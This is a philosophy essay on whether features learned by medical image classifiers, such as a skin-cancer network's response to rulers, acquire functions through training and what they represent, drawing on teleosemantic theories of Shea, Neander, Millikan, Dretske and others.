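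Shea excludes accidental reinforcement. If a scratch on the lens appeared in one malignant picture, a network might learn to respond to it without the response acquiring a function. The ruler is different because it accompanied the label for a systematic reason: dermatologists measure the moles that worry them.

#### One network and no rivals

The main objection is that gradient descent modifies a single network instead of choosing among variants the way the infant does when it tries out different cries. In the two-cue example, the ruler's weight starts at zero, so the ruler feature has no effect on the output before the first update. The algorithm increases the weight because it calculates that a slightly larger one would lower the loss. The first increase is therefore due to an effect the feature would have had, whereas a selected-effect function is supposed to rest on effects that something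 actually had.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers a related difference, that mutations are random while weight changes are directed towards a lower loss. It argues that this doesn't matter because both processes optimise something, which provides a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. This argument is too quick, because a ball rolling into a valley also steadily reduces its height, yet nobody thinks that its position has a function or that a ball stuck on a ledge has malfunctioned. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* also emphasises optimisation, and takes a thing's meaning to be what it has been optimised to reflect. But calling a process optimisation doesn't answer the objection without an account of how it differs from mere downhill movement.

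A better reply starts from the second update, when the ruler feature already affects the output and that effect helps determine the size and direction of later updates. If the feature made the answers worse, training would reduce its weight again. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight lasts only if the loss keeps restoring it. The ruler feature's weight then persists because of what the feature has been doing, which is not true of the ball's position. Natural selection likewise explains why a mutation spreads or survives, but not why it first appeared.

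Sometimes there are real variants too, because engineers often train several networks and keep the one that does best on pictures held back from training. In the two-cue collection, a network that uses only the lesion has an average loss of 0.33, and one that makes the best use of both the lesion and the ruler has 0.25. Anyone who chooses between them by loss on held-back pictures from the same hospital will keep the one that uses the ruler.

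#### Rocks on a beach

If persistence alone could create functions, they would be everywhere. Soft rocks on a beach wear away sooner than hard ones, but a rock's hardness is not *for* resisting erosion. Garson first answered that the rocks do not form a population, because they don't affect each other's survival. Critics then described rocks that do affect each other's survival by smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain.

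In a later revision, Garson requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect each other's prospects by using common resources, as animals do at a water hole. Colliding rocks don't qualify, because they damage each other without using a common resource. Garson had neurons and animals in mind, but features in a network come close to meeting the condition. They all gain weight by reducing the same error, and once the ruler feature has reduced it, less error is left for the lesion feature to reduce. The fit is imperfect because a feature that receives no updates doesn't disappear, but it does fade under weight decay, so the comparison is more convincing for networks trained that way.

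Garson also discusses a way to keep the reproduction requirement, which Brandon Conley defends using an idea from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Something that doesn't reproduce can derive a function from the mechanism that made it, if producing such things is that mechanism's own function. The mechanism that makes a synapse is part of an evolved brain, while the one that makes a classifier is a training procedure that engineers used to get a cancer detector. The ruler feature's function would therefore depend on the designers' intentions, and might be to help detect cancer.

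Gradient descent is at best an unusual kind of selection, but most of the reasons for thinking that learning gives an infant's cry a function also apply to a trained weight. One could object that selected-effect functions require reproduction or competing variants, but then neither the ruler feature nor the lesion feature would have such a function of its own. The objection therefore doesn't support the view that the ruler feature's acquired function is to detect cancer.

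### Selection of and selection for

Even if training does select features, the ruler feature in the original example correlated with both rulers and cancer, so we need the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* it. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, explains that there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the cause.

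Sober's example is a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. In *From Toys to Games*, the balls inside differ in size and colour. If the smallest balls are all green, shaking the toy moves the green balls to the bottom, so there is selection of green balls. But there is selection only for being small, since a small red ball would also fall through.

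The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that nature contains facts about which of two traits was selected for when the two always occur together. He argued that only a mind that chose one of them, or a law about which traits are fitter, could create such a fact, and that evolution has neither. Sober replies that causes are enough. Fodor admits that the way the toy works settles what it sorts for, and Sober sees no reason why mechanisms in nature can't do the same.

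The dispute is more concrete for a classifier because both its designers' intentions and a mechanical training process shaped it. The designers were thinking of cancer, but the update formula contains only the feature, the label and the current score. To repeat the red paint test, we have to change whether the mole is cancerous while keeping the picture and its label the same.

Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, and the ruler agrees with the label in 800 of them. A later review finds that 300 of the labels were wrong, all of them in pictures where the ruler and the label agreed. The ruler therefore matched the actual disease in only 500 pictures, no better than chance. Its first update was still 0.6, because the formula used the uncorrected labels, and the ruler's connection with cancer could affect the update only through them. If someone had corrected the labels before training, the first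 update would have been zero.

Cancer therefore corresponds to the colour of the balls. Training selected for responding to rulers because rulers were correlated with the label. If the labels were mostly right, this was also selection of a feature that tended to accompany cancer.

Perhaps the feature was selected for agreeing with the label instead. Responding to rulers made the feature agree with the label, and agreeing with the label lowered the loss, so both were causes of its success. Similarly, zebras' stripes deter biting flies, which helps striped zebras leave more offspring, and biologists usually say the stripes are for deterring flies. Shea would choose the step that contributes most directly. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help reinforce the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly.

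By Shea's test, the function of the whole network is to match the label, because that directly lowers the loss, and one part of the network contributes by responding to rulers. Whether we take the function to be matching labels or responding to rulers affects how we judge the network on a picture where the ruler predicts a different label from the one given, but neither function is detecting cancer.

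Training likewise strengthened the lesion feature's response to ragged borders because ragged borders went with the label. It would have done the same if the labels had recorded something other than cancer that also went with ragged borders. So a network can acquire a feature that is very good at finding melanomas even though training did not directly select it for finding them.

### How learning recruits an indicator

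The philosopher Fred Dretske's 1980s account of learning is more favourable to the view that the ruler feature is for detecting cancer. It begins with an internal state that already indicates some condition, meaning that the condition reliably holds when the state occurs. Suppose a bird has a state that responds to orange wings, and most of the orange butterflies in its wood taste foul. After a few bad meals, the state begins to make the bird turn away. Learning has made the state a cause of behaviour because of what it indicated, and this gives the state the function of indicating that condition. If a harmless orange butterfly later triggers the state, the bird can be making a mistake.

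Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained on labelled examples meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. So do systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. Butlin does not think these criteria are sufficient, and counts only the reinforcement learning systems as agents, because only their training is sensitive to the effects of their outputs.

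The butterfly's taste punishes the bird whether or not anyone has labelled the butterfly correctly. A skin-cancer classifier doesn't treat patients during training, and no patient's health affects its weights. Training scores its answers only against the labels, so training recruited the ruler-sensitive state because that state correlated with the label.

Someone who thinks the feature's function is to detect cancer can reply that cancer helps explain why rulers correlated with the malignant label. Melanomas tend to look worrying, so dermatologists measured them, and later tests showed that they were malignant. If nearly all the labels were correct, the ruler feature succeeded in training because it roughly indicated cancer, just as the bird's state succeeded because it roughly indicated bad taste.

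This explains reasonably well where the correlation came from, but less well what training responded to, because the 300 wrong labels would have produced the same update even if rulers had no connection with cancer. The comparison with the bird also fails here, since no mistaken label could have taught the bird to avoid orange butterflies that tasted fine. It is better to conclude that training recruited the ruler feature as an indicator of the label. Whether the feature *represents* the ruler, the label or the disease is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on whether the feature's content comes from what produces it or from how the rest of the network uses it.

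### How much history each case supplies

We can conclude that training selected a feature for responding to a correlate only if we know that the correlate was correlated with the label in the training images and that the feature's response to it grew or survived because of that correlation.

#### Skin-cancer classifiers

Novoa and his colleagues reported that rulers were correlated with malignancy in their network's training images. If the network has a feature that responds to rulers and raises the score for "malignant", training probably selected it, at least in part, for responding to rulers. However, they published no measurement showing that the network has such a feature. The network was probably Esteva's, which was first trained on everyday photographs, so a ruler-sensitive feature could also have an older function. Garson accepts that old and new functions can coexist, even when they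 conflict. For example, the brain's reward system can have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex and an acquired function of pursuing cocaine.

The ISIC 2019 collection gives a better idea of how strong the selection could be. Rulers appear in only about 1% of its pictures. If four in five pictures with rulers show melanomas, and pictures without rulers don't affect the ruler's weight, the first update is about 0.006 at the signal strength used earlier, a hundredth of the update in the two-cue example. Many engineers use versions of gradient descent that enlarge small updates, so the difference may be less extreme in practice. But training on this collection still selects only weakly for building a ruler detector from scratch, though a network might easily use one it already had.

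The response of the commercial network Moleanalyzer-pro to ink and scale bars is well documented, but nobody has published enough about its training history to show how the response arose. Training could have selected for the response to ink, or it could be a by-product of selection for responding to blue-white veils, or a reaction to unfamiliar input with no acquired function.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version of Morgan's canon, a rule from the study of animal behaviour: researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can explain its performance. This is sensible when asking whether Moleanalyzer-pro can recognise melanoma, but it doesn't justify assuming that training selected ink detection, because an accidental resemblance between ink and a veil is as low-level an explanation as a learned shortcut.

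#### Chest X-ray models

The evidence about what training selected for is strongest for the pneumonia networks, because Zech and colleagues varied the link between hospital and label themselves. Their results support the conclusion that training selected for responding to how a hospital's images look, but not that it selected for responding to the metal marker in particular. Training would have reinforced responses to any trace of the hospital to some degree, and nobody showed that the pneumonia network had a separate feature for the marker.

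The original pneumonia labels may also be a real example of training selecting a feature for reasons unrelated to the disease. To the extent that Mount Sinai's looser labelling rule raised the share of its X-rays labelled as pneumonia, training rewarded the network for learning which hospital's rule applied.

The first COVID-19 detectors are nearly as clear a case, because the source of an image matched its label almost perfectly. The chest drain is harder because patients who had one also had, or had recently had, a collapsed lung, so a network could have learned to use the drain from entirely correct labels. The published counts of drains come from test images. The training images from the same collection were probably similar, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether training selected the feature for responding to drains or for responding to the larger collapses that often need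 them.

#### The wolf classifier

In the 20 wolf and husky photographs, snow agreed with the label every time, so its average product with the label was 1, the highest possible value. Labelling the animals correctly did not lower that value. Any feature of the animal that also separated all 20 photographs would have had the same average product, and which one the classifier learned to use would then have depended on which signal was stronger. In the test pictures the classifier followed the pale area near the bottom, which suggests that this signal was stronger.

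The training changed only the readout, not the features borrowed from Inception. On Garson's account, it is hard to say that the new training retained those features, since they were never at risk of being removed. Retention applies more naturally to the readout's weights, which made pale patches count towards "wolf". Dretske's account fits the features better, because recruitment means connecting an existing indicator to a new output. On that account, a borrowed feature could acquire a second function from 20 photographs without changing.

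## Does a ruler-sensitive feature represent the ruler or the cancer?

Even if training selected a feature for responding to rulers, the feature may not represent rulers. Training strengthened the response only because rulers appeared more often in images labeled "malignant". The ruler and the label therefore both help explain why the feature is there, and cancer helps explain the label, so the feature might represent any of the three. Philosophers have long argued over the same puzzle in animals, usually with the example of a frog.

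### The frog and the black dot

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond, most such things are flies or other edible insects, so the frog usually gets a meal. But it also snaps at an inedible pellet flicked past it. The state in its visual system that triggers the snap might represent a fly, or food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. The state misrepresents the pellet if it represents a fly or food, but not if it represents a small, dark, moving thing.

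Fodor used the frog in 1990 to argue that selection cannot determine whether the frog's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that all the flies in the frog's surroundings were small, dark, moving things and vice versa. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them just as much. A biologist could therefore describe the state's function either way, and content that depends on the biologist's choice of words isn't a natural fact about the frog.

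Neander argues that the usual reply isn't enough. That reply is that selection *for* something depends on causes, and that flies kept frogs alive by being nutritious, not by being dark. She imagines a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope climb higher, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. Every step helps the gene to spread, so selection favours all of them. Likewise, the frog's visual system responded to small, dark, moving things and thereby got the frog fed. Both steps contributed to its success, and they would have done so even if many small, dark things had been inedible.

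The ruler feature raises the same difficulty. Training favoured it both for responding to rulers and for thereby raising the score on pictures labelled "malignant". We need a theory of which part of this history determines whether the feature represents the ruler or the cancer.

### What triggers the feature

On Neander's theory, the content of a simple perceptual state depends on what selection favoured the visual system for responding to. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A frog's eyes and brain are not sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The frog's perceptual state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake.

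*The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (Egan 2022) describes the evidence from toads that Neander uses. Toads turn towards worm-like shapes, which have a constant width and move in the direction of their length. Certain cells in the toad's midbrain become active for such shapes and trigger the turn. They don't respond to prey that fails to move like a worm, so "prey" would be a poor description of what they respond to. On Neander's theory, the cells' activity can still misrepresent what is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

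If the ruler feature responds to rulers whether or not the picture shows a cancer, Neander's theory suggests that it represents rulers. On this view, its response to a ruler beside a harmless mole is correct, and the same response to the edge of a plaster would be an error.

Neander needs a further condition to rule out the image on the frog's retina as what its visual state represents. A fly reflects light, the light forms the image, and the image triggers the state. The frog responds to the fly *by* responding to the light, not the other way round, so the state represents the thing in front of the frog.

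The corresponding causal chain in a clinic is longer. A melanoma makes a mole look alarming, a dermatologist lays a ruler beside it, a camera records the ruler, and the pixels activate the feature. One could say that the network responds to cancer by responding to rulers. Neander's further condition might then imply that the feature represents the cancer. The frog case doesn't raise this problem, because being nutritious doesn't cause a fly to look small and dark.

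Neander can answer that the feature represents cancer only if selection favoured responding to cancer, and training didn't. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures with 300 wrong labels, the ruler feature received its full first update although rulers had no connection with the disease. But a similar argument counts against saying that the feature represents the ruler. If an engineer had replaced the real rulers in the training pictures with pasted images, leaving every pixel the same, the updates would have been the same too. A frog that snapped only at pictures of flies would starve, but a network would learn just as well from pictures of rulers that never existed. So, strictly speaking, Neander's theory may support only the content "ruler-like pattern in the picture".

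That distinction rarely matters to a doctor, but it affects how we describe the Heidelberg group's test with digitally added scale bars. The feature was correct about those pictures if it represents a ruler-like pattern, but not if it represents a physical ruler on the skin.

Under this theory, a feature can still misrepresent. If it gained its weight by responding to blue-white veils, which is one explanation of the same group's ink test results, then it represents a veil, and it misrepresents ink as a veil when it responds to ink.

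### What the rest of the network needs

Millikan's theory gives more weight to the system that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. On this theory, the content of a state is what had to be true of the world, on past occasions, for the consumer to succeed by using the state in the normal way. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. The frog's prey-catching system fed the frog only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the frog's state means "food there" and is mistaken when a pellet triggers it.

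The state doesn't have to be caused by what it represents. It also doesn't have to be very reliable, as long as it matched the condition often enough for the consumer to benefit. A ruler that accompanies cancer in 80% of cases would be enough.

In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski made up a story to show a strange consequence of Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind animals, until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among snorf, the kimu would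 eagerly approach it. A kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

Laying a ruler beside a harmless mole is the same experiment as planting the flag that draws the kimu towards the snorf. The network raises its cancer score, and Pietroski would take this as evidence that the feature represents the ruler. Millikan accepts the consequence for the kimu, but replies that we should distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Without that distinction, a tortoise couldn't recognise something as food, since it can't see that something is nutritious.

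The obvious consumer of the ruler feature is the readout, which turns it into a higher score. During training, a higher score reduced the loss when the label was "malignant", whether or not the label was right. On Millikan's theory, the feature therefore seems to mean something like "labelled malignant", which matches "cancer" only if the labels are right.

One standard objection to Millikan has less force for classifiers than for frogs. A frog that swallowed an infected fly, or that snapped while a crow stood nearby, didn't benefit from its meal. Critics say that Millikan must therefore give the frog's state the absurdly detailed content "uninfected food with no crow about". A classifier's loss depends only on the score and the label, so the only condition for success is that the score matches the label.

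Neander's objection that appealing to consumers may only move the problem is harder to dismiss. We can describe a consumer's function in more than one way. The part of a frog's brain that controls its movements may have the function of turning it towards food, or towards small, dark, moving things. Similarly, we could say that the readout's function is to raise the score for pictures that would be labelled malignant, or for pictures with rulers. Neander concedes that Millikan can also appeal to the conditions that explain past success. For the ruler feature, though, those conditions support the view that it represents the label.

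We could say the feature represents the disease rather than the label if we treat the doctor who relies on the classifier as its consumer, because the doctor succeeds when the patient has cancer, whatever the label recorded. But no doctor's success or failure affected the weights during training. Doctors' results could affect them later, for instance if a company kept the versions that led doctors to miss fewer biopsy-confirmed melanomas.

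Recent work on language models also suggests that features represent the training data. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that a language model's features first represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training on human judgements redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and annotations. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network encodes words, and concludes that an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears rather than the thing the word names. If the same reasoning holds for a skin classifier, its features concern the pictures and what people said about them. Neither paper discusses image classifiers, and the comparison fits labels based on opinion better than labels based on a biopsy.

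### Shea's account of the frog and the network

Shea's theory doesn't require identifying a consumer, which is an advantage for a network with thousands of features feeding into one another. It starts from the system's *task functions*. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it reliably in varied conditions and if selection, learning or deliberate design explains why it does. A state represents a condition if the correlation between them helps explain how the system performs its task, without relying on a further correlation.

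The frog's state correlates with small, dark, moving things, but this correlation helps explain how the frog catches flies only if we add that such things are often flies. The state's correlation with flies helps explain it without that addition, so Shea concludes that the state represents something like a fly at a particular place. If the kimu were simple enough, he would similarly say that their state represents the snorf-free direction.

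Shea doesn't discuss shortcuts, so we have to work out what his theory implies for the ruler feature. The simplest case is a classifier that has one feature and answers "malignant" whenever that feature is active. Its task function, acquired in training, is to match the labels. The feature's correlation with the label explains directly how the classifier does this, while its correlation with rulers explains it only if we add that images with rulers tended to be labelled malignant. So, as with the frog, the feature represents "labelled malignant".

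Shea also offers a practical test, which he warns is fallible. We ask which correlation would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger. Suppose rulers agree with the label in 80% of pictures and the feature detects their presence or absence correctly 90% of the time, with its mistakes unrelated to the label. The classifier then matches the label in (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 74% of pictures. Tracking rulers perfectly would raise this to 80%. If 95% of the labels are right, tracking cancer perfectly would raise it to 95%. Tracking the label itself perfectly would raise it to 100%, so by this test too, the feature represents the label.

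The result of the test also depends on the choice of task. Shea allows that a designed system can have a task function because someone intended it to produce a certain outcome. If the task is to find cancer, tracking cancer perfectly scores 100% and tracking the labels only 95%. He sets such functions aside when explaining where content originally comes from, because they depend on what the designer already has in mind.

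A real classifier has many features, and this changes the answer. Shea examines ALCOVE, a small network from 1992 that learns to sort objects into two categories. Its first layer responds to properties such as size and brightness, its middle layer to individual objects, and its last layer to the category. Shea assigns different contents to the different layers. We could interpret all three as registering the category, the early ones less accurately, but that would leave out how the network sorts an object, which is by recognising it first. He says the same of human vision, which represents an object's size, shape and speed on the way to recognising it as a fly.

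A skin classifier with a lesion feature, a ruler feature and a readout is more like ALCOVE than like the frog. The better interpretation is that one feature represents a ragged border, the other represents a ruler, and the final score represents how likely the picture is to show a malignant lesion. If both features meant "labelled malignant", we could no longer explain that the network reached its answer by combining evidence from the skin with evidence from the ruler.

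This verdict is firmer if the network uses the ruler feature in several ways. In a network that chooses between ten diagnoses, a ruler might raise the score for melanoma and lower the score for a common wart, so no single diagnosis would fit as the feature's content. The verdict is less firm for a network with only two answers, because a ruler feature that matched the label perfectly would always push the score towards the correct answer. Shea's practical test still favours the label there. But for ALCOVE's middle layer, where the test was inconclusive, he relied on which interpretation better explained how the network worked. By that standard, the ruler is the better interpretation of the feature.

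Two features could therefore respond to exactly the same pictures but represent different things, because one belongs to a simple network and the other to a complex one. Similarly, a smoke detector that sets off a sprinkler plays a different part in its system from a smoke reading that a chemist combines with twenty other measurements.

### A harmless mole beside a ruler

In the two-cue network from the previous section, a ruler beside a benign-looking mole raises the estimated probability of cancer from 3% to 31%. Suppose the mole is harmless, but 31% is high enough to send the patient for a biopsy. What the feature represents determines where the mistake lies.

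If the feature represents the ruler, it is correct, because there is a ruler. The problem lies in the step from the ruler to the higher score. That step was sound in the training collection, where 31% of the benign-looking moles with rulers were malignant. It fails at a clinic where the photographer puts a ruler beside every mole, because a ruler there is no evidence of cancer. The network still applies a generalisation about one hospital to patients at another.

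If the feature represents the ruler, that explains why it behaves the same way at both clinics and why engineers might repair the classifier by retraining only the readout. It also explains how another program could use the feature for a different purpose, such as finding the scale of a photograph. But it doesn't explain why the feature raises the cancer score. To explain that, we have to look at the readout's weight and the training data that produced it.

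If the feature instead represents cancer, it misrepresents the mole, and the readout responds appropriately to that false representation. This reading explains why the feature raises the score. It also treats the failure at the new clinic as a failure of the feature, as Shea thinks a theory of content should. Against Neander, he argues that contents like "small black thing" don't help explain why a toad does badly after moving to a place full of small black things that aren't flies.

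But the feature would be a peculiar representation of cancer. It would be wrong on 20% of the pictures in the training collection and, if one mole in 20 is malignant, on 95% of those at the new clinic. It would miss every melanoma photographed without a ruler, however obvious, and respond to every ruler photographed without a melanoma. We could predict this pattern exactly if we took the feature to represent rulers, but not at all if we took it to represent cancer.

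The content "labelled malignant" is a problem for new patients, because nobody has labelled their pictures when the classifier processes them. The content would have to be something like "would have been labelled malignant by the people who labelled the training pictures". This makes sense, and it means the feature is wrong about the harmless mole if those people would have labelled it correctly. It also means the feature's accuracy depends on the labelling habits of a hospital that the patient may never have visited.

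Mallory's paper uses an idea of Millikan's that might reduce the conflict. Some simple representations both describe a situation and direct a response, as a beaver's splash both indicates danger and directs other beavers to dive. Millikan calls these pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in Doctor Dolittle, and Mallory argues that word embeddings are among them. If we treat the ruler feature this way, it could describe a ruler and direct the readout to raise the score, and we could explain its effect without putting "cancer" into the description. However, Millikan's own method for finding what a representation describes still leads to the label, so anyone who argues that the feature describes a ruler also needs Neander's or Shea's reasons.

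*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), includes the example of someone who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. A commenter proposes that this is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. By that standard, someone who expects a horse's brown coat with 50% confidence and a cow's patches with 50% confidence hasn't misidentified anything.

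On this proposal, a 31% estimate for the mole isn't a mistake at the training hospital, even though the mole was harmless. The same estimate is a mistake at the new clinic, where perhaps only about 3% of such moles are malignant. The proposal works well for the classifier's final answer but less well for the ruler feature, which makes no prediction of its own. A two-answer classifier also makes too few predictions to reveal much about what its parts represent.

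For a classifier with many features, "ruler" is the best-supported content for the ruler feature. Neander's and Shea's theories both support it, and this content predicts how the feature behaves. "Cancer" has the least support of the three candidates, because even the theory that assigns a content beyond the ruler assigns the label.

### How classifiers differ from frogs

Fodor's argument assumes that flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together. Few features of medical pictures correlate so closely with the label. In the two-cue collection, the ruler and the label disagree in one picture in five, and each disagreement affects the weights. The 20 wolf and husky photographs come much closer to Fodor's assumption, because every wolf picture had snow and no husky picture did. But snow is not a property of the wolf in the way that being small and dark is a property of the fly.

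Researchers can also separate the correlate from the target by photographing a harmless mole with a ruler or removing the ruler from a picture of a melanoma. This alone isn't a great advantage over studying the frog, because a biologist can offer a frog a pellet instead of a fly. Everyone in the debate agrees that the frog will snap at the pellet, but they disagree about whether that is a mistake.

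A greater advantage is that researchers can separate rulers from cancer before training, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs in a pond where the small, dark things are poisonous and the large, pale ones are food. Zech and his colleagues did something similar with hospitals and pneumonia, and their networks changed accordingly. Such experiments can settle what training rewarded, but Neander's antelope example shows why they may not settle content. A complete history would show that the feature responded to rulers and thereby matched the labels, but the theories would still differ on which of these facts fixes its content.

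The labels are a deeper difference, as with Dretske's bird, because a fly feeds a frog no matter what anyone has called it. In the forum dialogue, Steve notes that a classifier that calls a raccoon a cat misrepresents the picture only by *our* standard, which is that it should pick out real cats. Training also supplies a standard, but it is agreement with the label. If the training pictures included raccoons labelled "cat", calling another raccoon a cat might be correct by the standard of training and wrong by ours.

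Given Butlin's distinction between kinds of learning, a medical system trained by reinforcement learning on how patients fared would more plausibly represent disease, although it too might learn to use rulers.

### Could there be no definite answer?

Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that the frog's state has no single content. Daniel Dennett sees no problem with this. David Papineau once thought that content was indeterminate in any creature without distinct beliefs and desires, but he later changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's indeterminacy is "well-behaved", more like the vagueness of ordinary words than a complete absence of meaning. He also thinks it helps explain why philosophers never agree about the frog. Shea accepts some indeterminacy too, and sees no reason to expect a frog to distinguish flying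 insects from flying nutritious objects.

The comparison with vagueness is less reassuring for the ruler feature than for the frog. "Flying insect" and "flying nutritious object" apply to nearly the same things, so a frog's state is usually right on both readings or wrong on both. But even in the training collection, one picture in five shows a ruler or a malignant lesion but not both, and at the new clinic nearly every picture does. If the feature's content is indeterminate between "ruler" and "malignant", there is often no fact about whether the feature is mistaken. Indeterminacy between "ruler" and "ruler-like pattern" would do little harm.

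In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that we should prefer a theory that avoids even the frog's kind of indeterminacy. Scientists may disagree about whether a dragonfly's neurons represent prey, a flying insect or a small target, but they don't generally conclude that there is no answer. Artiga also rejects the view that the neurons represent all the candidates at once. That view avoids indeterminacy, but it implausibly implies that a dragonfly sees a black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito. It would be no more plausible to say that a ruler-sensitive feature represents "malignant mole with a ruler and a malignant label".

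As Shea describes it, Artiga's own solution is that content depends on the properties that explain why the candidates tend to occur together. This may be the theory most favourable to the view that the feature represents cancer. Melanoma causes the ragged border, leads to the malignant label through a biopsy, and leads to the ruler through a dermatologist's concern. The same theory would probably not imply that the hospital-sensitive features in Zech's networks represent pneumonia, because the researchers created the correlation between hospital and diagnosis when they rearranged the collections.

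Shea objects that the property behind a correlation may not be the one that matters for success. He imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, almost all of which are inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the look and smell of the plant, and the plant explains why that look and smell occur together. But the frog needs water, and it wouldn't fail by spawning in a pool somewhere else. Similarly, melanoma may explain why rulers went with the labels, but training would have rewarded the use of rulers just as much if something else had produced the same correlation.

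### Does it matter what the feature represents?

Egan thinks that Neander has won the argument with other teleosemanticists about toads, but that winning it matters little. To explain how a toad recognises prey, scientists identify the cells responsible and find out exactly what activates them. They can do this without knowing anything about the toad's evolution. Nobody can say what the cells' function is until this has been done, so the function can't have been part of the explanation. Calling the cells' activity a representation of a worm-like thing is, in her words, "a gloss that adds nothing of theoretical significance".

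Her criticism applies even more easily to a classifier, because engineers can inspect every weight. Once they know that a feature responds to rulers and how much it adds to the score, they can calculate its effect on any picture without deciding whether it represents the ruler or the cancer.

Egan still allows for mistakes. If an adding machine receives 57 and 43 and gives 99, it has miscalculated, because we are interpreting it as a device that adds. The standard comes from the mathematical function the machine computes, not from its history. A classifier that calls a harmless mole malignant usually hasn't miscalculated in this sense, since the computer has multiplied and added the numbers correctly. On her approach, it fails because the calculation no longer suits the surroundings. She notes that a calculation that helps an animal see edges would help it only in some environments. Similarly,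 the ruler calculation helped to find cancer at a hospital where doctors measured the worrying moles, but it fails at a clinic where they measure all of them. This explains the failure completely without appealing to contents or to functions acquired in training.

The ruler feature might not represent anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Butlin's 2020 proposal that a state needs an "active consumer" to count as a sensory representation. One process in the consumer must generate behaviour, and a separate one must adjust that behaviour to the surroundings. A readout that multiplies the feature by a fixed weight doesn't obviously meet this condition, so on Butlin's proposal the feature might influence the diagnosis without representing the ruler, the label or the cancer.

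The forum dialogue gives the main reason to consider a feature's training history anyway. Researchers usually identify features by finding which inputs activate them. If a feature responds to horses and sometimes to cows at night, they may conclude that it has two meanings. The two speakers suggest that it could instead be a horse feature that is sometimes wrong. They also suggest that, on the standard teleosemantic account, researchers would have to examine what training selected it for. The response to ink in the Heidelberg group's test raises the same question, since it could be a learned shortcut or could occur only because ink happens to look like a veil.

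Egan can describe the response to ink without choosing between these histories, and her description would predict the classifier's answers equally well in either case, but it wouldn't explain how the response arose. If ink was correlated with melanoma in the training pictures, a new network trained on them would probably learn to use ink again, so the engineers should change the collection. If the response came from an accidental resemblance, there would be no correlation to remove, and the engineers would need to add pictures of harmless moles with ink. They need the training history to choose the right repair, though they could choose it without using the word "represents".

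## Can designers' intentions give a feature a function that training did not?

Engineers may need a feature's training history to repair a classifier, but they can't learn from it what the repaired classifier should do. An engineer who removes a classifier's response to rulers does so because she wants it to detect melanoma, and that standard comes from people. It is fairly easy to show that designers' intentions set the standard for the whole classifier, but harder to show that they also give a function to a feature that nobody asked for and perhaps nobody knows about.

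### What the whole device is for

Makers of medical devices must put their intentions in writing. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's "intended purpose" as the use the manufacturer states on the label and in the instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. Where relevant, the instructions must also specify the intended patients and users. The intended purpose helps determine whether software is a medical device. A program sold for diagnosing moles is a medical device even if it contains the same network as a program sold for sorting holiday photographs, which is not.

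Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, a device's "intended uses" depend on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. Evidence of this intent can include advertising, the device's design and the circumstances of its sale. A company that sells a melanoma detector therefore can't excuse its false alarms by saying that it privately intended the device to detect rulers.

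If the instructions for a network say that it helps dermatologists recognise melanoma, then that is its intention-derived function, whatever training rewarded. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, similarly holds that a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained to predict the next piece of text.

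The details of a design can't be the whole standard, though. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, imagine a cancer-diagnosing AI with a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as its design plan specifies, but it still ought to recognise them. In a worse version, a line in the design makes the program crash whenever it receives a picture of a simple tumour. Even if any cancer-diagnosing AI has certain duties because it is a thing of that kind, Simion and Kelp argue, those duties can't come from the design plan, because only particular products have design plans, not general kinds of product.

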